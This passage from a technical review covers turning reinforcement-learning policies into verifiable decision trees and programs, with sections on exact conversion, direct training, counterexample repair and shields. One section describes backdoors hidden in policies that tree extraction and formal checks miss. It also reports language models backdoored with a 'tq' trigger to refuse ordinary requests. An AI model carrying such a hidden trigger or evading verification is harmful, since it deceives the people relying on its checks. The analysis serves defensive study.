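Farooq and Iqbal say that their bounds are not provably conservative. They name three approximations: the trees don't match the networks exactly, the purities treat the networks' departures from the trees as random, and the statistical model of the other drones is estimated from samples. They varied some of these and found little change. For example, setting every purity to 1 lowered the collision probability from 0.3 to 0.25 per cent. For three drones, PRISM could check the whole team at once, and this joint check gave 0.10 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent from the sum over pairs.

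Their worst-case argument for seven drones doesn't work, however. They take the error in each pair's collision probability to be at most 0.08 percentage points, multiply it by 21 pairs to get 1.68, and conclude that the total stays well below the limit of 1 per cent. But 1.68 alone exceeds the limit, and adding the computed probability of 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent. Even with five drones, adding ten errors of 0.08 percentage points to 0.3 per cent gives 1.1 per cent, which is also above the limit.

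The figure of 0.08 is the amount by which the collision result changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for the statistical model, not a proper upper limit. If that was the change in the total for the whole team, as their description suggests, then multiplying it by 21 is far too pessimistic. The real error may well be small then, but the study gives no worst-case figure for it.

For future work, they propose a sounder approach that would replace each estimated probability with an interval, much as Bacci and Parker did for networks that act at random. They expect this to raise the bound on collisions from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still within the limit. It would account for the sampling error in the model of the other drones, but not for the disagreements between the tree and the network.

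Some of the results also don't fit the study's description of the task. According to the study, the drones start at random positions anywhere on the grid. The probability that two such drones are in range of each other, meaning within 8 cells, is about 0.34, so a given drone has none of its four teammates in range in at least 0.66⁴, or 19 per cent, of the starts. The team therefore can't have been connected at every step in 94.3 per cent of episodes, as reported. Either the drones start closer together than the study says or the connectivity requirement means something narrower. The study also gives the networks' success rate as 73.8 per cent, although they captured all three targets in only 48.2 per cent of the simulated episodes.

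The simulation, which doesn't depend on the trees, is therefore the strongest evidence that the networks seldom collide. Anyone who replaced the networks with the trees would need to check the trees themselves, without the random actions that the purities add.

### Exact copies

There is no gap between the original policy and the tree if the two agree in every state, which is possible when the original is a complete table. *Controller synthesis* computes such a table from a model of the system, listing for every state the actions that are certain to keep the system safe. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020), the tool mentioned earlier, turns these tables into trees that copy them exactly. On five of its ten case studies, it produced trees with fewer than ten tests.

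The tool splits the states like CART, but continues until all the states in a leaf allow the same actions. It can also stop earlier, as soon as they share an allowed action, and keep only that action. In both cases, the tree can only take actions that were already allowed in each state. If every allowed action leads from a safe state to another safe state, the tree can never leave the safe set, and no new proof is needed. The tree doesn't have to generalise, because the table already covers every state in the model.

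*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) gives a cruise-control example in which a car must stay close to the car in front without hitting it. The controller's table has 300,000 lines, and a standard tree that keeps all the allowed actions has 987 nodes. Tests based on the equations of motion reduce the tree to 11 nodes, and this version was readable enough for Ashok and colleagues to find a bug in the original model. If each leaf keeps only one action, the tree shrinks to 3 nodes. The car is still safe, but it slows to its minimum speed and never catches up with the car in front.

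Keeping only one action can also break a guarantee that the system will reach a goal. Suppose a state allows two actions, waiting and moving forward. A policy that waits a few times and then moves forward reaches the goal, but a tree that keeps only "wait" never leaves that state. Ashok and colleagues point out that the synthesis tool can prevent this by listing only actions that make progress.

In principle, a table of safe actions for each state could also help with a surrogate. Any policy that always picks an action from the table is safe, so the network would only have to do so in every safe state, rather than agree with a particular tree. Network verifiers handle single decisions like these much better than long runs. But somebody has to compute the table first and could then run it directly, so this makes sense only if the network performs better than the table would.

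Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action on every possible input. They let the network control the system but verify the tree, since any proof about the tree's behaviour also holds for the network.

Each test in the tree checks either whether one of the network's hidden units is active or which of two actions has the higher score. The paper's smallest example has one hidden unit, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The network gives its first action a score of 0.001, its second a score of 0, and its third the output of the hidden unit, then takes the action with the highest score. The first test checks whether x is at most 0. If so, the unit is inactive and the network takes the first action. If not, the third action's score is x,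 so a second test compares x with the first action's score, 0.001. The tree has three leaves and needs no variable for the hidden unit.

In larger networks, a test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so the leaf regions have slanted sides. Before adding a test on a unit, the algorithm solves linear programs to check whether the unit can be active at some points in the current region and inactive at others, and it skips the test if not. This keeps the tree far smaller than a list of every combination of active and inactive units, but the tree can still become very large. For a network with two hidden layers and cart-pole's four inputs, Chang and colleagues' upper bound on the tree's size grows as the eighth power of the layers' width, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by 256.

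The experiments used small networks, and the conversion always took less than a minute. Verification became up to 21 times faster on a mountain-car task, but at most twice as fast on cart-pole, where the networks had one or two hidden layers of eight units and the horizon was 25 steps. When the solver treated a whole cart-pole run as one formula, it couldn't get past 10 steps in 60,000 seconds with either the network or the tree. Exact conversion guarantees that the tree agrees with the network, but the checker still has to handle all the complexity of the network, which an approximate tree leaves out.

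A tree also stops being exact when it has to handle states that weren't in the table. In *1–2–3–Go!*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) solve small versions of a problem, such as a protocol with two or three participants, and learn a tree from the optimal decisions. They then apply the tree to versions too large to solve. The results were mostly close to optimal where they could check, but they say they can't guarantee this for the largest versions, which the method is intended for.

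### Rare and triggered behaviour

A network may also contain behaviour, accidental or deliberate, that almost never appears. A *backdoor* is a response that somebody plants during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with backdoors that make a policy trained by reinforcement learning perform badly after an adversary takes a particular sequence of actions. To find that sequence, the method searches for the adversary's actions that most reduce the policy's return, using as few simulated episodes as possible.

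Suppose a neural network oracle behaves exactly like the example tree from the first section, except that it goes left when x is between 7.30 and 7.31 and v is between 4.10 and 4.11. If the recorded states are spread evenly over a square from 0 to 10 in both variables, only one in a million is in this trigger region, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. In that case, the extracted tree goes right in the trigger region, as it does in the states around it, and its fidelity on the data is 100 per cent. The tree also passes the check that it goes right whenever x is at least 5 and v is at least 2, although the oracle violates this specification.

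Replacing the network with the tree removes the backdoor, but it would also remove a useful emergency manoeuvre that the network performs only in rare states. CART cannot distinguish the two when the data contain neither. If the tree is a surrogate, the backdoor is still in the system, and the proof draws attention away from it. The transfer bound does not protect against this, because it assumes that episodes begin from the usual start states, and an attacker who knows the trigger can steer the system into it.

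The trigger may also lie outside the tree's inputs. If a network reads camera images and reacts to a small mark in one corner, a tree that reads only positions and velocities can't represent the reaction, even if the dataset contains thousands of examples of it. Those examples would at most look like noise in the labels.

No published experiment appears to have tested what an extracted tree does with a backdoor, so this argument rests on how the trees are trained. The nearest experiments are on language models. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse ordinary requests that contained the letters "tq", then trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers to 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained "tq", the students did not pick up the backdoor, and refused requests with "tq" no more often than requests with other pairs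 of letters.

When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended in the trigger "tq", the students refused 95 to 97 per cent of requests that ended in it. In two of the three model families, students trained on the same poisoned prompts without a teacher refused nearly as often, so the presence of the trigger in the data mattered most there. In the third family, the student needed the teacher, and 60 triggered prompts were not enough.

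One result comes close to the surrogate problem. In one family, the teachers had learned the trigger only at the end of a request, but they also refused 44 to 89 per cent of requests with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of such requests. Anyone who tested only a student this way would have badly underestimated the teacher's backdoor.

Language models are a poor guide to the details, because the student models had already learned from much other text and refuse readily, whereas CART has no earlier training. Sumit and colleagues also cite work on triggers built from common words, which can survive distillation even when the full trigger never appears in the data. A similar trigger for a tree would have to combine input values that are individually common, so that ordinary examples push the tree towards the hidden behaviour.

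DAGGER's loop collects states that the network would avoid, so it may uncover some rare behaviour by accident, but it does not search for triggers. Searching the network itself, as *Plan2Cleanse* does, is more likely to find a trigger, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A solver could determine whether the tree and the network ever choose different actions, but it would have to analyse the whole network, which the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

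## Training and repairing trees with reward

A small tree can't copy everything a network does, and an algorithm that trains it to match the network's actions may keep the wrong parts of the network's behavior. VIPER weights its training examples, but it still uses a tree's own return only at the end, to pick the best of its finished trees.

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, call the drop in performance from network to extracted tree "information loss". On a task where a motor has to swing a pendulum upright, and a perfect score would be close to zero, their network scored −169 in validation. A tree extracted from it, with five levels of tests, scored −1,251. Their alternative, SYMPOL, trains the tree on reward from the start, so there is no network to copy.

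### Why trees resist gradient training, and how SYMPOL gets round it

Reinforcement learning usually improves a network by changing each weight slightly in the direction that raises the return. Finding that direction requires the slope of the policy's output with respect to the weight. In a tree, the slope with respect to a threshold is zero almost everywhere. If the threshold in the example tree moves from x = 3 to x = 3.01, the action changes only for recorded states whose x lies between the two values, and there it switches abruptly. The choice of variable is even harder to improve this way, because no small step leads from a test on x to a test on v.

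One solution is a *soft* tree, in which a state near the threshold goes partly down both branches and every leaf contributes to the action. Soft trees train well, but they then have to be hardened into ordinary trees. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, a soft tree scored the full 500 on cart-pole but only 128 after hardening.

SYMPOL keeps the tree hard whenever it acts. For each test, it stores a score and a threshold for every variable, and it tests the variable with the highest score. If that variable has the value s and the threshold τ, the result of the test is

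$$\text{round}\big(\sigma(s-\tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For s = 3.2 and τ = 3, σ is 0.55, which rounds to 1, so the state follows a single branch. The true slope after rounding is zero, but SYMPOL uses the slope of σ before rounding, about 0.25. It treats the choice of variable in the same way. This method, called a *straight-through* estimator, gives a slope that is strictly wrong but often points in a useful direction.

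The rest is ordinary PPO. The tree acts in the environment, with a probability for each action in every leaf, while a second model, the *critic*, estimates how much return to expect from each state. The *advantage* Â of an action measures how much better it turned out than expected. PPO then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

$$\min\big(r\hat A,\; \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big),$$

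where r is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and the clip function keeps r between the two limits. With the usual ε of 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20 per cent earns nothing extra, which discourages large jumps. SYMPOL's critic is a neural network, but it serves only for training and is no part of the finished policy.

Updates can change a tree's behavior sharply, because a change to the first test can send most states to different leaves. SYMPOL therefore gradually lengthens the runs between updates, to 128 times their initial length. Without this, its average reward on a lunar-landing task was −178 instead of −57.

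The table compares SYMPOL's trees with the network and with trees that Marton and colleagues extracted from it by a method similar to DAGGER. Each score is an average over 25 episodes, and higher is better:

| | Network | Extracted, 5 levels | Extracted, 8 levels | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Lunar landing | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |
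| Mountain car | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Average number of nodes | – | 60 | 292 | 51 |

SYMPOL has a large advantage on the pendulum and lunar lander tasks, and its trees are the smallest. On the other tasks, the eight-level trees score close to it or slightly higher. VIPER's trees, which Marton and colleagues tested on the three tasks with discrete actions, scored about the same as the other extracted trees. Training a tree directly avoids the loss from copying a network, but on lunar landing SYMPOL still scores almost 300 points below the network.

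Training for reward can also produce a tree that has not learned the intended behavior. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a grid with patches of lava, where the goal was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but the tests at its nodes showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did agents using other kinds of policies trained on the same grid. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that looks for the goal.

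### Regrowing the tree, or hardening it gradually

In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) train a tree without differentiating through it. Their algorithm, DTPO, starts with a single leaf that gives all actions the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and calculates how the action probabilities in each visited state should change to raise the return. It then uses a version of CART to grow a new tree that predicts the changed probabilities. For example, if pushing left worked well where x was below 3 and badly elsewhere, the target probability of pushing left might be 60 per cent below 3 and 40 per cent elsewhere, and CART would put a split near x = 3. DTPO keeps the new tree only if it improves the training objective. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree it has found, with each leaf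 fixed to its most likely action.

DTPO builds each tree from scratch, so it can lose learned behavior for situations that the latest 10,000 steps don't cover. Vos and Verwer treat this as a reason to use large batches. It is also a safety concern, because a branch for a rare emergency could disappear in any round where the emergency doesn't occur.

They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER copied a Q-network, and a PPO network served as a second reference. Five of the tasks show the pattern:

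| | Q-network | VIPER | PPO network | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 306 | 367 | 493 | 494 |
| Robot in a three-dimensional grid | 0 | 0 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Slippery ice, 12 by 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on the other seven, though some of the differences are tiny and each average comes from only three training runs. In the three-dimensional grid task, VIPER's tree earned no reward because the network it copied earned none. In the ice task, where the Q-network was good, VIPER's tree was far better than the one DTPO trained directly.

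*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains short programs of the form "if this condition holds, take action A; otherwise, go on to the next condition". Each condition compares a weighted sum of the inputs with zero, so it makes a slanted split. During training, the program's length is not yet fixed, and the policy is a mixture of shorter and longer programs. An earlier method, π-PRL, trains such a mixture and then keeps only the most likely program. On a maze task for a four-legged robot, the mixture scored 363, but the program it kept scored −506, and further training raised this only to −224.

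DiPRL makes the mixture settle on one program while training is still going on, by penalising its entropy

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d,$$

where p_d is the probability that the program ends at level d. Two equally likely lengths give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 split gives about 0.06. Hu and colleagues prove that the final cut discards a share of the probability no larger than H, so a mixture with low entropy has little left to lose. Their bound leaves out another change at the end, when each gradual condition becomes a hard one. In the experiments, though, the finished program for the maze scored 220. On cart-pole, the method found a program with a single condition that earned the full 500. It pushes left if

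$$-0.16 - 0.31x - 2.1v - 6.6\theta - 2.3\omega > 0,$$

and otherwise right, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. A checker would have only two regions to deal with, though the boundary between them is slanted.

Direct training doesn't require gradients. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) finds factory-scheduling programs by randomly changing their structure and tuning the constants separately. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a controller's structure and an evolutionary algorithm to tune its constants.

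### What still speaks for extraction

Extraction can use any strong existing policy, however it was trained, and needs only a standard tree learner. SYMPOL depends on several special measures, such as giving the tree and its critic different architectures. When Marton and colleagues gave them the same architecture, the cart-pole score fell from 500 to 136. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, VIPER took up to eight hours and DTPO usually no more than two, but VIPER spent most of that time training the Q-network, a step that an engineer who already has a good network can skip.

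The published comparisons also depend heavily on the oracle. VIPER's trees scored 367 on cart-pole in Vos and Verwer's study, 480 in Marton and colleagues' and 500 in Hu and colleagues'. On lunar landing they scored −169 in one study and 164 in another, and on the DoorKey puzzle 0.96 and 0.55. Differences in tree size and task settings may explain part of this variation. Hu and colleagues report large gains over VIPER on a task where a running robot has to clear hurdles (724 against −1,107), but the oracle that VIPER copied there scored only −780. On two of their other tasks, where the oracle was strong, VIPER's trees did better than DiPRL's programs. These results show that direct training is worth trying when no good oracle is available or when the tree has to be very small, but not that it is better in general.

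A tree trained directly with reward cannot serve as a surrogate for a network, because it never copied the network and so provides no information about it. The SYMPOL, DTPO and DiPRL papers all mention verification or safety as a motive, but none proves that its policies are safe.

### VESPA: using failed proofs as training data

A tree trained on reward can fail a formal check, like an extracted one. Bastani and colleagues repaired their toy Pong tree by hand after studying the failing trajectory. VESPA automates this kind of repair, using a verifier that follows reachable sets of states. König and colleagues write that VESPA can start from any tree whose tests each use one variable, but they report repairs only for trees trained with SYMPOL.

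VESPA starts each round by running the verifier, which stops at the first step where a set of states leaves the safe region. Training from those states would be pointless because the failure has already happened, so VESPA uses each set's recorded actions to go back to an earlier point.

The example tree shows why training has to start several steps before the failure. In the simple model used earlier, the position changes by the current velocity, and each push changes the velocity by 1. Suppose a state is unsafe when x exceeds 12, and the verifier reports x = 14, v = 5 after three pushes to the right. One step earlier, the state is x = 10, v = 4, and either action leads to x = 14. Two steps earlier, it is x = 7, v = 3, and even three pushes to the left take the system through x = 10 and x = 12 to x = 13, which is unsafe. Three steps earlier, it is x = 5, v = 2. Two pushes to the left from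 there stop the system at x = 8, so training that starts from this state can find a way to avoid the failure.

VESPA goes back ten steps on cart-pole. On mountain car, where the car must reach the top of the hill within 200 steps, it goes back to the start, because an early action may have caused the failure. VESPA then retrains the tree with PPO for 100,000 steps. Half of the episodes begin in the regions it has traced back, and half begin from the usual start states so that the tree still performs well from those. All the traced regions are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their size. With ten regions, one episode in 20 would start in each, even in a region so small that ordinary training would need millions of episodes to reach it once.

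The verifier then checks the new tree. On cart-pole, VESPA keeps the tree if the proof covers at least as many steps as before. On mountain car, the tree must be safe when started from a larger share of positions than before. If the new tree fails this test, VESPA goes back to the previous one and retrains it with different random numbers. The loop runs for at most 11 rounds on cart-pole and five on mountain car.

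### How much the counterexamples contribute

König and colleagues also ran the same loop without the counterexamples, so that every training episode began from the usual start states. This version still used the verifier to accept or reject trees, and on cart-pole both versions gave a penalty of 100 for reaching an unsafe state, which the original training had not done. Many cart-pole proofs stopped at the memory limit described earlier, so the later figures for proved steps are lower bounds:

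| | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean steps proved at the start | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| After two rounds | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
| At the end | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Runs that reached the memory limit | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mean return at the end (496 at the start) | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs proved safe | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mean return at the end (84 at the start) | 92 | 92 |

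On cart-pole, the loop without counterexamples achieved a measured gain of 21.4 steps, about three quarters of the 28.9 achieved with them. Extra training, the new penalty and the rule for accepting trees could each have contributed to the gain without counterexamples, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The counterexamples mainly made progress faster. After two rounds, the gain was twice as large with them, and the loop without them needed ten rounds to match it. The true difference at the end is probably larger than the table shows, because more of the runs with counterexamples stopped at the memory limit. Neither loop reached a proof for all 200 steps.

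The evidence from mountain car is weaker. There were 60 pairs of runs, one with counterexamples and one without, and both runs in a pair began with the same tree and random seed. Both loops ended with a proof in 42 pairs, only the loop with counterexamples did in 11, and only the loop without them did in four. If the counterexamples made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 per cent of the time. This calculation may overstate the evidence because it treats the pairs as independent, although they began with only six different policies. In the pairs where both loops succeeded, the counterexamples reduced the average number of rounds from 2.7 to 2.2.

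The absolute result is still impressive, because none of the original mountain-car trees was safe. The proofs cover every start position, whereas König and colleagues put the coverage of earlier proofs at 15 to 30 per cent.

The repaired cart-pole trees lost return, but the median fell only from near 500 to 492, so a minority of runs account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that retraining caused it, because training episodes end at step 200 while the return covers 500 steps, so a tree can let the cart drift slowly towards the edge without penalty. But the loop without counterexamples had the same limit and lost much less. Episodes that begin in the middle of a run are shorter still, which may have made the problem worse. If the controller has to run for 500 steps, a proof for 200 steps does not cover the remaining 300.

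When VESPA succeeds, the guarantee belongs to the repaired tree, which runs the system alone, with nothing watching over it.

### Loops with a statistical guarantee

In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a learner proposes a solution, a verifier looks for violations, and the learner tries again with the violations added to its data. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) applies this method to battery charging, and *SMC-ES* (2026) applies it to control policies in general. In both, the verifier samples the system's behaviour, so the guarantee applies directly to the policy that runs the system, but it is statistical.

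SMC-ES aims for an (ε, δ) guarantee, which usually means that the probability of failure is below ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. With ε at 0.001, the ten-level cart-pole tree would rightly pass even though it failed from 12 of 100 million start states. The loop may also never finish, since the verifier could in principle keep finding new counterexamples.

### Programs that guard a network

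A verified program can also protect the network it came from. The shield mentioned earlier comes from *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019). For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, its program is the rule

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega,$$

which pushes against the lean and against the motion. To prove it safe, a solver looks for a function E of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, at most zero in every start state, and never rises from one step to the next under the program. The system then always stays in the region where E is at most zero, however long it runs.

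This proof covers only the program, so Zhu and colleagues keep both policies and use the region to choose between them. At every step, the network proposes an action and the model predicts the next state. If that state lies inside the region, the system takes the network's action; otherwise it takes the program's. Either way, the system stays inside the region, so the guarantee covers the network and the program together. In their pendulum simulations, the system never needed the program's action. The shield typically added a few per cent to the running time.

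A small program can shield a large network because the program only has to be safe, while the network provides the performance. The two don't have to agree in every critical state, as they would if the program were a surrogate for the network. The shield would also block an action triggered by a backdoor if that action led out of the region, but it wouldn't stop harmful behaviour inside the region.

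Zhu and colleagues' program stays fixed once they have found it. If its safe region is small, the shield may block many good actions. REVEL, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, improves the program and the network in turn. Its policy in state s is

$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \phi,\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

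where f is the network, g is the verified program, φ is a safe region that g never leaves, and P^# gives every next state that the model considers possible.

REVEL starts with a safe program written by a person, then repeats three steps. It trains a network to imitate the program. It then improves the network with reward while the program and its region stay fixed as a shield. Finally, it extracts a new program from the combined policy of network and shield. The new program divides the states with slanted cuts and uses one linear formula in each part. REVEL chooses these formulas only from ranges that it can prove safe. It never has to verify the network, and the combined policy is safe during and after training. VESPA does not guarantee safety during training, so its retraining belongs in a simulator.

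Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control problems. It prevented unsafe actions in many cases where standard methods, including one designed for safe learning, did not. It also found better policies than a version with a fixed shield. Their theoretical bound on its performance gets worse the more often the shield overrides the network, because the network learns nothing useful from those steps.

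The two systems handle errors in the model differently. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues replaced part of the equations of motion with Taylor polynomials, much as Bastani and colleagues did in their stability proof, so the guarantee strictly covers only the approximation. REVEL's model has to include every motion the real system can make, so its guarantee extends to the real system if the bounds are right. Both shields rely on the model and a reading of the state at every step, and can let a dangerous action through if either is wrong.
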